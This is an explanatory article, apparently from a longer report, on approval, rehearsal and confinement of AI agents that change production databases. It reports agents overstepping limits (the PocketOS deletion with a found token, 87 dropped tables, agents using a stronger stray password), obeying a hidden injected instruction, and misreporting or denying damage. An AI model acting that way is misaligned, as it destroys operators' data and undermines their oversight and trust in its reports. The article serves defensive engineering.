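Auto mode's 89 percent comes from plainly dangerous commands. Agents trying to be helpful produce harder cases. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier test on 52 of these, taken from real sessions in which an agent had gone further than an employee wanted. Auto mode let 17 percent of them through, though with so few cases the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. In a separate set of 10,000 ordinary actions, it wrongly blocked 0.4 percent.

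In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history. The shop's case would be even harder, because somebody did ask the agent to cancel the overdue orders.

Auto mode's reviewer also receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so the agent can't persuade the reviewer to approve something. It also removes tool output, partly to keep out hostile text, so if a dry run printed "4,912 orders", the reviewer would not receive that number.

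Wu and colleagues, who built Caper, tested how much seeing a command's effects helps a reviewer. They wrote 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking command damages a protected file. They paired each with a harmless task that had the same request and command, so a reviewer who saw only the request and command could not tell the two apart.

The agent caused harm in 62.7 percent of the dangerous tasks when it ran in Claude Code with auto mode's own reviewer. Harm fell to 6.9 percent when Caper replaced that reviewer, using the same model but giving it a report of what the command had done. One task was a database migration that also dropped three tables. Auto mode allowed it because the user had asked for that exact command, but Caper blocked it because the database file had shrunk from 32 to 20 kilobytes.

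The researchers also tested Caper's reviewer without the report, giving it the whole conversation and having it predict the command's effects. This prevented slightly more harm than using the report of observed effects, but the reviewer blocked the command in 61.8 percent of the harmless twins, compared with 1.0 percent when it had the report.

This is strong evidence for basing approval on a rehearsal, although the reviewer was a model and its makers designed the benchmark. The damage was also out of place, like the damage that agents noticed with YoloFS, because a migration shouldn't shrink a database by a third. The shop's wrong cancellations, however, look like part of the task, so a model would need information about the invoices to catch them.

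### Stating what the agent may change

Reviewers often lack that kind of knowledge because nobody has written it down. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of writing it down. They ran Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on 128 tasks such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old files from a range of tickets. The benchmark's answer key permits the agent to delete only the user's own files, but the request doesn't mention this limit.

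During these runs, the products' automated reviewers approved 54 to 93 percent of the actions that went beyond what the answer key allowed. They were not significantly more likely to block a forbidden action than a permitted one. In 132 of 143 cases, the action broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor the output of the agent's tools.

The researchers then added the missing rule, such as "only files that belong to this user", to each request and had the reviewers judge the same actions again.

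| Reviewer | Forbidden actions approved: original request | Forbidden actions approved: rule stated | Permitted actions blocked: original request | Permitted actions blocked: rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

A more capable model did not make up for a missing rule. With one, Codex's reviewer approved 82 of 84 forbidden actions, up from 77. More information about the files and jobs reduced the overall number of misses only when the rule was also present. Across ten model set-ups, the share of forbidden actions approved fell from 58 percent to 9 percent with the rule alone, and to 1 percent with the rule, the tools' output and details of each target.

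Codex's reviewer rates how well the user has authorised an action and how risky the action is. Some of the remaining errors occurred when it rated the authorisation as low but still approved the action, usually because the damage looked small or reversible.

The rules helped the agents even more than the reviewers. When Yang and colleagues reran all the tasks with the rules in the requests, none of the three agents proposed a forbidden action in 384 runs.

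These rules came from the answer key, so they were always correct and complete. The benchmark also leaves its requests vague on purpose. A business has no answer key, and writing down the right rule is the hard part. If somebody at the shop had written "cancel only orders with no payment in any table", the agent would probably have got the job right the first time. A diff is most useful for revealing rules that nobody thought of beforehand, as happened when people saw 4,600 delivered orders on the list.

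### Who should approve a production change

There is a good case for making automated review the default in everyday work, because people approve nearly every permission prompt and many turn the prompts off. An automated reviewer takes seconds and stays equally strict throughout a long session. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August 2026, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps.

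Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. In its earlier account of auto mode, it also warned that the feature can't simply replace careful human review of such changes. This doesn't conflict with the 13.6 percent figure, which comes from people clicking through prompts on a system that wasn't theirs. Nobody has measured how much a careful reviewer catches in a familiar system, and it could be much more. But a company can't assume that its reviewers are careful just because the stakes are high.

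The shop can use both automated and human review. An automated reviewer can check every command, and a program can compare the diff with the rules people have written down. That leaves the manager with perhaps a few diffs a week and questions that depend on knowing the business. Sending the manager every command as well would use up attention on the decisions where people have done worst.

The shop could also test its own sign-off the way Anthropic tested permission prompts. From time to time, it could add a group of wrong cancellations to a preview, make sure that the preview cannot lead to a real run, and record whether the manager objects. Ten tests would be enough to expose a reviewer who approves almost everything, but not to prove that a reviewer is reliable, because someone who catches only 74 percent of bad changes still has about a 5 percent chance of catching all ten.

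## Making the approved change the one that runs

The manager rejects the 4,912-order diff, and the agent corrects its script. A new rehearsal lists 312 orders, all unpaid, and the manager approves the change on Monday afternoon. The fourth premise is that the run then makes exactly this change.

A lot can go wrong after approval. The orders may change, or the agent may rewrite the script. A retry may carry out the same action twice, and the real run may have effects that the rehearsal missed. The agent may also change the data without using the approved script. An approval is only a record of a decision, so it prevents none of these problems unless a program compares it with what is about to happen and can stop the run.

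### When the data changes

Suppose the script runs on Tuesday morning. By then, 9 of the 312 customers have paid, and 14 other orders have passed the 30-day mark.

If the agent runs the approved script, it cancels 312 − 9 + 14 = 317 orders. The script's condition excludes the nine customers who paid. But nobody has reviewed the 14 new orders, and one of them might belong to a customer who has agreed to pay in instalments. Comparing the row count with the approved number is a weak safeguard, because the count would still have been 312 if 9 orders had passed the mark instead of 14.

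The shop can avoid this by running the approved list instead of the script. The harness saves the 312 order numbers and their old values in a table when the manager approves them, and the real run uses that table:

```
UPDATE orders AS o
SET status = 'cancelled'
FROM approved_changes AS a
WHERE a.approval_id = 58
  AND o.id = a.order_id
  AND o.status = a.old_status
  AND o.payment_date IS NULL;
```

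PostgreSQL returns `UPDATE 303`. The command skips the nine orders that now have a payment date. It also skips the 14 new orders because they aren't on the list, so they have to go in the next diff.

Cancelling 303 of 312 orders is fine, since each cancellation doesn't depend on the others. Other changes have to be applied together. If a script moves stock from one warehouse to another and only half of the move passes the check, the shop's records will be wrong. A script like that should roll everything back when any row fails the check, and somebody should then approve a new diff.

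### Which changes should stop the run

A stricter check could refuse to cancel any order that has changed in any way since Monday. It would also refuse when an employee had only added a note to an order that was still unpaid, and the manager would have to review that order again unnecessarily.

In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) measured how often different checks cause such needless refusals. They used sixteen operations, such as restarting a failed job, deleting a file or granting a role. While an operation was pending, a second program changed the data. Some changes made the operation unsafe and others were harmless. For example, an agent might be about to publish a dataset that has passed validation. If the validation result changes to "failed", the agent should not publish it, but a change to an audit counter makes no difference.

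One study compared three checks in PostgreSQL, each built into the command that made the change. The first checked a counter for the whole database, the second a version number that goes up whenever the row changes, and the third only the facts that made the operation safe.

| What the check compares | Harmless changes that caused a refusal | Extra hazards stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Counter for the whole database | 100% | 3 of 5 |
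| Version number of the row | 80% | 3 of 5 |
| Facts that make the operation safe | 0% | 0 of 5 |

In the main test, all three checks prevented every unsafe change. Without a check, 45.5 percent of the operations were unsafe. The 80 percent rate of needless refusals reflects the design of the test, in which four out of five harmless changes affected the row itself, so it doesn't predict the rate a real business would see.

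In another test, sixteen programs changed data at random times. When 70 percent of those changes were harmless, agents safely completed 77.8 percent of their operations with the check on relevant facts, 33.5 percent with the version number and 3.5 percent with the counter for the whole database. That counter would probably be impractical for a shop that takes orders all day.

Checking only relevant facts works only if somebody knows which facts are relevant. The researchers added five hazards that their list of facts didn't cover, such as an expired approval, and the check let all five through. The version number check stopped the three that changed the row, but nothing stopped the two that changed only other tables.

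The version number may be worth its extra refusals for the shop's cancellations, because a needless refusal means the manager has to look at one order again, but a wrong cancellation could lose the shop a customer. A carefully written list of facts would work better for a routine job that makes thousands of changes an hour.

Neither check detects a change in another table, which is where the shop records invoice payments. Suppose a customer who had planned to pay by card asks for an invoice instead and pays it on Monday evening. The order's row doesn't change, so its old values and version number still match.

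Adding a condition that no invoice payment exists may not be enough. Zheng and colleagues tested a similar condition with a script that deleted a file record only if no other record referred to it. The script correctly kept the record when the reference was already in the database. When another program was still saving the reference as the deletion began, the script deleted the record in all 100 trials, because PostgreSQL checked the data as it stood before the other program had finished. Requiring both programs to lock the file's row first fixed the problem and added about 0.2 milliseconds to a typical deletion. To do the same, the shop would have to change both the software that records invoice payments and the script that cancels orders.

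The check also has to be part of the write. When a program checked the data and then wrote in a separate step, changes deliberately timed to land between the two steps made it fail as often as a program with no check. With random timing, at most 0.2 percent of its writes were unsafe. That risk is small for one order, but it is easy to remove.

The model should not supply the version number either. In one variant, the check used the number that the model had written in its request, and 4.9 percent of the decisions led to an unsafe change. None did when the harness recorded the number itself. In 43.7 percent of its requests, Phi-4-mini, a small model, wrote a different number from the one it had received. Sometimes the row then changed to the version that the model had written, so the check passed. Most of the other models copied the number reliably, and the larger commercial models probably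 would too, but storing it in the harness takes no extra work.

### When the script changes

Between Monday and Tuesday, the agent might also rewrite the script to fix a typo or make it faster. This can't affect the shop if the real run uses only the approved list. But some jobs are hard to reduce to a list, and for those the approval has to identify the exact script, usually by its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents. Changing a single character of the script changes the hash.

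Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Commits*, propose a system that records approvals in a form that a program can check. Each decision goes into a ledger, to which programs can add entries but whose existing entries they can't change. The entry includes a hash of the approved item and a copy of the evidence that the reviewer saw. A component called the commit adapter performs the final action, and it does so only if four conditions hold:

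1. The steps that the job actually went through include the required kind of approval. If cancelling more than 500 orders takes the finance director's approval, the manager's approval isn't enough.
2. The decision follows the version of the approval rules that the system fixed at the start of the job, and relies only on ledger entries that existed then.
3. The item that the adapter is about to use has the same hash as the approved one. If the reviewer edited it, the ledger holds hashes of the original, the edit and the result.
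4. If the decision reuses an earlier approval or comes from an automatic rule, it passes extra checks. A reused approval, for instance, needs matching circumstances, a reviewer who is still entitled to approve, and a ledger entry of its own.

None of these conditions compares the live orders with the diff. If the manager approves the script, its hash will still match on Tuesday, and the adapter would let it cancel 317 orders. The shop is protected from this only if the manager approves the list of orders with their old values.

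The evidence for the design comes from replaying old records, not from using it. Bindschaedler and colleagues converted 271,035 public records of people reviewing code, translations and writing suggestions into ledger entries. They could reproduce the hash of every reviewed item that had survived. They also ran the program that checks for missing approvals on 999 artificial workflows, and it made no mistakes. These results show that the records can hold the necessary information and that the checking code works on the faults it was written for, but not how the system would perform in a business. The researchers did not test whether an agent could get around the adapter.

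The replay does give a reason to be careful with old approvals. In the translation records, the researchers tried an automatic rule that skipped human review for short passages that seemed low-risk. In about 63 percent of the additional reviews it skipped, the rule's decision differed from what the human had done, which was usually to edit the text. An edit doesn't prove that the original was wrong. Still, a manager's approval of a similar batch last month is a poor reason to skip the diff, particularly when the data has changed completely since then.

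### When a retry repeats the action

Suppose the database cancels the 303 orders, but the connection fails before its reply reaches the harness. The model receives only a timeout error and issues the command again. With the approved list, the second run changes nothing because the orders no longer have their old status. Checking old values would also have helped with the discount script that took 10 percent off some products twice, since a shoe already reduced from $100 to $90 would no longer match its old price.

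Refunds are more dangerous because the money goes to an outside company. Many payment services accept an idempotency key, a unique label for a request. If the service receives a second request with the same label, it doesn't pay again. The approval should also work only once.

Agents may also retry after a refusal, and how often they do depends on the information in the refusal message. Zheng and colleagues tested four small models in 1,839 cases where the data had changed and no retry was safe. The models retried in 48.2 percent of cases when the message included only a notice that the version had changed and a possibly outdated copy of the data. The rate fell to 26.6 percent when the copy was current, to 5.2 percent when the message also included a notice that a required condition no longer held, and to 1.6 percent when it included the specific condition and the value that had broken it.

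The check would have blocked these retries too, but a model that keeps retrying wastes time and may try to finish the task another way. "Order 20611 not cancelled: customer paid on Monday at 18:40" is therefore a better message than "version conflict".

### EffectMatch: comparing the outcome with the approval

All of these checks look at what is about to run, so they would miss the effects of a trigger that a developer added after the rehearsal. *Beyond Approved Actions* presents EffectMatch, a program that compares the actual changes with the approved ones before they become permanent.

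EffectMatch starts with the approved outcome, *A*, which lists every lasting change that the approver accepts. For the shop, *A* might contain 312 orders changing from "awaiting payment" to "cancelled" and 312 new emails in the queue. The agent can't write or edit *A*. EffectMatch ties *A* to the person or system that approved it, the current state of the data and a single run.

When the agent requests the run, EffectMatch checks that the approval is still current and marks it as used. If the program then crashes, the approval stays used, so a restart can't repeat the action under the same approval.

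EffectMatch next checks the routes through which the command could make a lasting change, such as a table, a trigger or a network connection. It must be able to record or block each of them, and it doesn't start if it finds one it can't classify.

The command then runs inside a database transaction that EffectMatch holds open. Triggers record every change to the tables EffectMatch monitors, including changes made by other triggers. EffectMatch also makes the database run any triggers that would normally wait until the commit. The resulting list of changes is the observed outcome, *E*.

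The verdict is *exact* if *E* is complete and equals *A*. It is *diverged* if *E* is complete but differs from *A* in any way, whether a change is extra, missing or has the wrong value. If EffectMatch can't confirm that *E* is complete, the verdict is *indeterminate*.

If the verdict is exact, EffectMatch repeats its main checks and commits that same transaction. Otherwise it rolls the transaction back. It also saves the decision, which other programs must consult before starting any work that depends on the change. For example, if the cancellations diverged, the job that puts the goods back on sale would not start.

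On Tuesday, EffectMatch would refuse the shop's whole batch. The nine payments have changed the state of the orders since the approval, and a run that cancelled 303 orders would not match an *A* that contains 312. The manager would have to approve a new diff. This check is stricter than running the list row by row, and it works better for changes that belong together than for separate cancellations.

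### How well EffectMatch worked

The main test used twelve tasks from shopping, customer support and travel. The researchers worked out the correct outcome of each task beforehand from the request, the starting data and the business rules. In one task, a customer wants to cancel whatever they still can in an order. The phone has already arrived, so they can cancel only the phone case, which hasn't shipped, for a refund of 35.

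The EffectMatch tests included correct runs of each task and runs with planted faults, such as a missing change, a repeated one or a refund of 36 instead of 35. EffectMatch committed all 36 correct runs and rejected all 117 runs with a wrong result. An ordinary workflow that backed out only when a tool reported an error committed all 117, because none of these faults caused an error. EffectMatch also accepted 27 runs in which a repeated action made no difference to the result, so it didn't reject runs merely for looking unusual.

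A larger test covered 206 tasks, each run three times per condition. EffectMatch again committed all 618 correct runs and none of the wrong ones. The ordinary workflow blocked 21 of the correct runs because the agent had hit an error and recovered from it. The researchers took *A* from a saved run that had gone well, so the test shows that EffectMatch can enforce a correct *A*, but not that a correct *A* is easy to write. The shop would similarly take *A* from the rehearsal that the manager approved.

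The researchers planted all of the wrong results in these tests. They also ran six tasks with live agents, for 108 runs, and the agents produced the correct result every time. EffectMatch at first failed to save three of those results, until the researchers changed how a run ends. The live test therefore shows that agents can work with EffectMatch, but not that it catches mistakes agents make on their own.

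The checks added only about one millisecond to a typical business task, and checking the possible routes added about 15 milliseconds in PostgreSQL. A bigger problem for a busy shop is that EffectMatch locks the tables it monitors during the run, so customers' payments might have to wait for a large batch to finish.

EffectMatch can do much less with outside services, because it can't hold an email or a refund open while it compares results. It has the most control when the agent can reach a service only through EffectMatch. It then builds the request itself from *A*, so the agent can't add anything, and reads back the result afterwards. With other services, it can restrict only the requests that pass through it and then check whatever evidence is available. In a test with GitHub, it detected all 40 planted changes to an issue's title and stopped the work that depended on them, but the wrong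 titles stayed in place. If a payment provider's reply gets lost, the verdict is indeterminate and a person has to find out whether the customer got the money.

An exact verdict also doesn't show whether the approval was right. If the manager had approved the first diff, EffectMatch would have compared 4,912 cancellations with 4,912 approved ones and committed them all.

### The PocketOS deletion

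Checks on the approved script can't help if the agent changes the data some other way. This happened in April 2026 to PocketOS, a small company that makes booking and payment software for car rental businesses. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, founder Jer Crane describes how Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database with a single request.

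The agent was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, where a login failed because two credentials didn't match. Although nobody had asked it to delete anything, it set out to fix this by deleting a volume, which is a storage disk at the hosting company Railway. It searched for a token, a kind of password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created that token to manage web addresses, but it also gave access to everything else in the Railway account. The agent sent the deletion request, and Railway carried it out without asking for confirmation. This erased the production data in nine seconds, according to Crane.

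Written rules did not stop the agent. When Crane asked for an explanation, it quoted instructions never to guess and never to run destructive commands without an explicit request, and wrote that it had broken them. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* and other reports repeated this "confession", but it is weak evidence about the cause because the model wrote it afterwards in answer to a question. The quoted rule on destructive commands was about git, a program for tracking versions of code, and did not mention storage volumes. Nothing outside the model enforced the instructions, as with Lemkin's freeze at Replit.

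Crane blames Railway even more than Cursor, and complains that Railway's tokens couldn't be restricted to one environment or one kind of operation. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, including ones for a single project or environment, but concedes that the token creation process didn't make the choice obvious. A staging-only token would probably have prevented the deletion. But the project tokens he describes are limited by where they work, not what they can do there, so Crane seems right that PocketOS couldn't have made one just for web addresses.

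Railway's dashboard already had a review step. According to Abdelwahab, it collects changes to a project and shows them as a diff, and nothing takes effect until the user deploys them. The dashboard also delayed deletions by 48 hours. The agent's request went through an older API that had neither protection. A sign-off at PocketOS would not have helped, because the agent wasn't running a script that anyone had planned to review.

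Crane wrote his account before he knew whether the data was recoverable. Two days later, as Tom's Hardware reported, he announced that Railway had recovered it. Railway has since applied the same delay to deletions made through the older interface.

### The 87 dropped tables

*Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Will Madden, 2026) mentions a similar accident involving Prisma, the database tool whose shadow database caused the July 2026 deletion. A user asked an agent to change one field in a database's structure, and the agent dropped 87 tables. The settings file contained the production database's address, and the tool did not check for this.

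Madden's explanation is plausible, although he works for Prisma and gives the case only a sentence or two in an article promoting a new version of the product. When Prisma blocked a destructive operation, its error message included the option that would override the block. A developer might stop and think at that point, but for an agent trying to complete a task, the message amounted to instructions.

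Prisma 8 removes the command that resets a whole database. It also marks each database with the version of its structure. Each planned change, called a migration, includes the version it starts from, and it won't run if the two don't match. This applies the same version check to a database's structure instead of a row. Madden says that it stops a migration from running on the wrong database, but it does so only if the databases have different versions. A test copy with the same structure as production would have the same marker, so a migration meant for one would run on the other.

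He also acknowledges that no tool can stop a program that has the production password from connecting directly and running any command. Prisma plans to offer a service that runs migrations itself, so that neither the developer nor the agent needs the password. The agent would instead get a token for requesting a migration. That would be an improvement, but the PocketOS incident also involved a token rather than a database password. Giving the agent a token is safe only if the service checks for an approval before it runs the migration. Madden mentions a backup before each migration but no approval.

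### Credential confinement

The remedy for both accidents is credential confinement, which means keeping the password or token for a change in a component that checks for approval and that the agent can't reach into. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that this used to happen by itself, because the person who approved a code change on GitHub usually also carried it out, using their own login. With an agent, the person may approve the change in one window while the agent holds a token that works with or without the approval.

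For the shop, confinement begins with two separate accounts. The agent's account can read the orders but not change them. Only the component that carries out approved changes can use the other account. To cancel the orders, the agent sends this component an approval number, not a command. The component looks up the approval, confirms it is current and unused, and runs the approved list, including its checks on the old values.

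The component should also run any rehearsals on the live database, because a rehearsal that rolls back needs the same permissions as the real run, as a dry run does in Kubernetes. Alternatively, the agent can rehearse on a copy, using a password that works only there.

The hardest part is making sure that the agent can't change production data by another route. The token at PocketOS was dangerous because nobody there knew what it could do. The shop therefore has to check every credential that the agent's programs can read, including those in old settings files, and judge each by what it permits rather than its intended purpose. It also has to check whether the agent can edit the approval records, the component's code or the database triggers, since that access could let it make unapproved changes without the password.

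Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest several ways to enforce the separation. The component can use short-lived tokens, each valid for one approved action. The network can block the agent's connections to production, so every request must go through the component. The operating system can run the agent in a sandbox without access to the credentials. These methods work well together, since a forgotten token does little harm if the agent can't connect to the service that accepts it.

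The way many developers work rules all of this out. The same researchers note that coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor typically run commands where the user's own credentials are within reach. A developer who can change production data from a laptop and runs an agent there has given the agent the same ability, regardless of the approval process. The shop would have to run the agent under a separate account, preferably on a separate machine. It can then test this by logging in as the agent and trying to cancel one dummy order without an approval.

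## Undo, backups and limited permissions

The shop can now make sure that only approved changes run, but it might not need the approval. The fifth premise is that review is worth the effort even if the shop can restore its data and restrict what the agent may do. Many engineers would dispute that.

### The case for skipping the review

They argue, in part, that reviewing every diff can take longer than repairing the occasional mistake. Suppose, with made-up figures, that the shop runs 30 scripts a month and the manager spends 20 minutes on each diff, or ten hours in total. If one script in 30 is wrong and restoring the data takes two hours, review takes five times as long as the repair, and the manager might miss the mistake anyway.

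Undoing a change from a backup also works just as well when nobody foresaw the mistake. But a reviewer has to recognise the mistake in a preview, and Anthropic's testers rejected only 13.6 percent of plainly dangerous commands.

The best-known accidents seem to support this view. The databases in the Replit, DataTalks.Club and PocketOS cases were all recovered because, as Kaya and colleagues point out, the data survived in places the agent couldn't reach.

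Most agent actions also seem reversible. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify 998,481 tool calls from customers' agents on its API, and only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The same study found that new Claude Code users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 percent of the agent's turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic concludes that good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, not approving every action.

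Among scripts that change live business data, the share is probably much higher than 0.8 percent. That figure is a share of all tool calls, including those that only read something, and nearly half of the calls were for software engineering. Claude also judged each call separately, so it would probably have classed the shop's UPDATE command as reversible, because the command contains no reference to email.

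### Backups against scripted mistakes

Kaya and colleagues tested the rival view's two safeguards, undo and limited permissions, in an experiment published in November 2026. In the first part, which involved no AI, they wrote 22 mistakes, such as dropping a table, deleting most of its rows or running a staging cleanup on production, and used a script to apply them to PostgreSQL, MySQL, MariaDB (a close relative of MySQL) and SQLite. They had marked every 50th production row as protected, and they counted a mistake as permanent loss if any protected row was still missing or wrongly altered after they had tried the database's own recovery tools.

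With no preparation, most mistakes were permanent. PostgreSQL lost protected rows in 17 of the 21 mistakes that applied to it, MySQL and MariaDB in 18 of 21, and SQLite in 15 of 17. Only one mistake ended differently on different databases, although the researchers had predicted that this would happen often. When a script dropped a table inside a transaction and then rolled back, PostgreSQL and SQLite restored the table, but MySQL and MariaDB did not because they had already committed the change.

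The researchers then repeated the mistakes with the minimum backup that each database's documentation describes. Permanent loss fell to zero on all four.

For PostgreSQL, this backup is a full copy plus an archive of every later change. An administrator restores the copy and replays the changes up to the moment before the mistake. Archiving is off by default, so a team that has never considered it won't have an archive. On MySQL and MariaDB, the restore brought back the rows but did not remove an administrator account that one of the mistakes had created.

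Kaya and colleagues describe the zero as a check that the documented recipes work, not as an estimate of how often they would save a business. They made each backup just before the mistake, and nobody used the database in between. In the shop, customers keep ordering. If the script runs at 9:00 and the manager finds out at noon, restoring the whole database to 8:59 undoes the 4,600 wrong cancellations but also deletes every order placed since. To keep those orders, the shop would have to restore the backup to a separate server and copy only the old statuses into the live database, which is slower and creates another chance for a mistake.

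### Live agents on nine databases

In the second part, language models made the mistakes themselves. Six small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, worked on nine database systems in 9,468 trials. Some of these systems are not conventional databases. Kafka stores streams of messages, OpenSearch is a search engine, and Valkey keeps its data mainly in memory.

The main comparison used four of the models and twelve tasks. Four tasks were ordinary, like marking an order as shipped. The other eight contained a hazard that the prompt didn't mention. In one, the agent had to free space right away after being told that the disk was 95 percent full. In another, it had to reset the staging data completely. Each system went through 432 trials with its standard settings and, if it has user accounts, 432 more with restricted permissions. None of the trials had a backup beyond what the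 system keeps by default.

The table shows how often protected rows were permanently lost. The last two columns leave out trials in which the agent destroyed only a spare copy of the orders table.

| System | Any protected rows: standard settings | Any protected rows: restricted account | Original rows: standard settings | Original rows: restricted account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassandra | 0% | under 1% | 0% | under 1% |
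| ClickHouse | 4% | 4% | 4% | 3% |
| Kafka | 11% | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| MongoDB | 7% | under 1% | 1% | under 1% |
| MySQL | 15% | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| OpenSearch | 11% | 4% | 3% | 3% |
| PostgreSQL | 14% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| SQLite | 16% | no accounts | 6% | no accounts |
| Valkey | 13% | under 1% | 11% | 0% |

Agents also destroyed protected rows on Cassandra, in 62 of the 432 trials with standard settings. Cassandra saves a snapshot before it empties or drops a table, and these snapshots restored all of the lost rows. ClickHouse keeps a dropped table for 480 seconds by default. The researchers tested its recovery within seconds, so a team that noticed the loss after the 480 seconds had passed would do worse than the results table suggests. The researchers also added the recovery tests for these two systems after seeing the first results.

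The spare copy accounts for more than half of the losses (215 of 392 with standard settings). In 154 of those trials, the prompt told the agent to remove everything not on a list, and the list left out the copy. Keeping a backup next to the data is still risky, because an agent or a colleague who is tidying up may see it as clutter.

### What a restricted account can't prevent

Least privilege means giving an account only the permissions that its task requires. It needs no attention from anyone once it is in place, and it works even if the agent is badly confused. In the scripted part of the experiment, the researchers compared it with a denylist, a filter that blocks commands matching certain patterns, such as an UPDATE with no condition. These are the main groups of mistakes on PostgreSQL, MySQL and MariaDB combined:

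| Mistake | Stopped by least privilege | Stopped by the stricter denylist |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping a table or database | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Wiping everything | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Changing a table's structure | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Deleting many rows | 3 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| Updating many rows | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Running a staging cleanup on production | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The restricted accounts could not drop or empty tables, so attempts to do so failed. But they could still delete and update rows, as most business tasks require. The denylist looks better than the restricted accounts on updates, though the researchers wrote it in the same week as the mistakes it had to catch. Its rule against an UPDATE with no condition would not stop the shop's script, which has an incorrect condition.

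The live agents showed the same pattern. Restricting the account stopped the loss of original rows on Valkey and Kafka, where the researchers could withhold the commands that had caused nearly all of that loss. It made almost no difference on PostgreSQL, MySQL, OpenSearch and ClickHouse. Sometimes the agent found a permitted way to do the same thing. When the restricted account blocked it from emptying or dropping a table to free disk space, the agent deleted rows from that table instead in 6 of 36 trials on PostgreSQL and 8 of 36 on MySQL. Some agents also used a password for a more powerful account that the researchers had left in a table, so a restricted account helps only if the agent can't reach stronger credentials.

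In one task, a customer support note contained a hidden instruction to delete cancelled orders. Agents that obeyed it caused 11 of the 21 losses of original rows on PostgreSQL with standard settings. Excluding that task, agents accidentally destroyed original rows in about 2 percent of all PostgreSQL trials. This rate does not predict losses in a real business, because the researchers chose most of the tasks for their hazards.

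An account that can change only order statuses would be well worth having for the shop, because it couldn't delete a customer or alter a price. But if it can cancel 312 orders, it can also cancel 4,912. PostgreSQL can restrict an account to particular rows, so the shop could protect every order with an invoice payment, though someone would first have to know that invoice payments matter.

### How far the experiment can be trusted

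The main caveat is that the models were small. Five have 4 to 12 billion parameters, and the sixth has 35 billion but uses only about 3 billion at a time. All of them ran on one laptop, and the researchers tested no frontier models or commercial agents. On Kafka, MongoDB and Valkey, the four main models completed only 8 to 26 percent of the ordinary tasks with standard settings. Permanent loss under standard settings also varied by model, from 3 to 17 percent of trials.

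A stronger model would surely write better commands, so the loss rates are weak evidence about current commercial agents. The results on backups and permissions should carry over better, because PostgreSQL drops tables and enforces account permissions in the same way however capable the sender is.

Four of the researchers' seven preregistered hypotheses failed, including the prediction about scripted mistakes on different databases. Another failed hypothesis was that more than a quarter of damaging trials would end with no proper account of the damage. The measured rate was 23 percent, or 20 percent after corrections. Three hypotheses passed, two of them largely because of how the researchers had set up the comparison. The third was that attempted damage would vary more between database systems than between models. It passed on the original measure, but the result became inconclusive once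 the researchers corrected the count and looked only at the hazardous tasks.

Anyone who relies on undo has to know what to restore, so the agents' accounts of the damage matter. Some agents never wrote a report. Those that did usually named what they had changed, but in at least 26 of 616 reports they missed or denied the damage. Kaya and colleagues therefore advise operators to compare the data before and after instead of asking the agent. The researchers make a database tool, but their advice applies whichever tool a business uses.

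### Delayed deletion

A service can also make deletion reversible by delaying it. Railway's dashboard already did this at the time of the PocketOS deletion, and its API has done so since April 2026.

Abdelwahab's *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway* describes a 48-hour delay before a volume is permanently deleted. Railway first records the scheduled deletion time and emails the administrators, then a background process waits. If somebody cancels in time, the process clears the deletion time and restores the volume. Otherwise, it permanently destroys the data.

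In the code from that earlier article, the delay was optional. A request that didn't ask for it, or that lacked details such as the user's identity, led to immediate deletion. When Railway extended the delay to all deletions through the API, it also began delaying the deletion of backups because, as Abdelwahab describes, deleting the PocketOS volume had made its backups look unavailable. The company keeps separate off-site copies in case of disasters like a data centre failure, whether or not a customer has set up backups.

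A delay is easy to provide and doesn't interrupt anyone's work, which makes it one of the best arguments for undo. But it depends on somebody reading the email in time, and a deletion at six on Friday evening becomes permanent at six on Sunday evening. It also covers only deletions. The shop's script overwrites 4,912 statuses without deleting anything, and no service delays that kind of change for two days.

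The shop could still use the idea by having its mail program wait a day before sending cancellation notices, which would give staff time to delete the wrong ones from the queue.

### From restorable rows to disclosed data

How much an undo achieves depends on what the script did and what has happened since. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) set three conditions for restoring something exactly. A full record of the earlier state must exist, the person responsible must be able to restore that state without anyone else's help, and the changed state must not have been seen, received or acted on by anyone outside. Grigorev's deleted course database failed the second condition because only AWS's support staff could restore its snapshot.

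The orders themselves are the easy part. Suppose the harness saved the old status of every order before the run, under run number 31. An hour later, the shop can repair the damage with one command:

```
UPDATE orders AS o
SET status = r.old_status
FROM run_log AS r
WHERE r.run_id = 31
  AND o.id = r.order_id
  AND r.old_status = 'delivered'
  AND o.status = 'cancelled';
```

This restores the 4,600 delivered orders and leaves the 312 unpaid ones cancelled. The last condition skips any order that staff have changed in the meantime, for example after a customer returned the goods.

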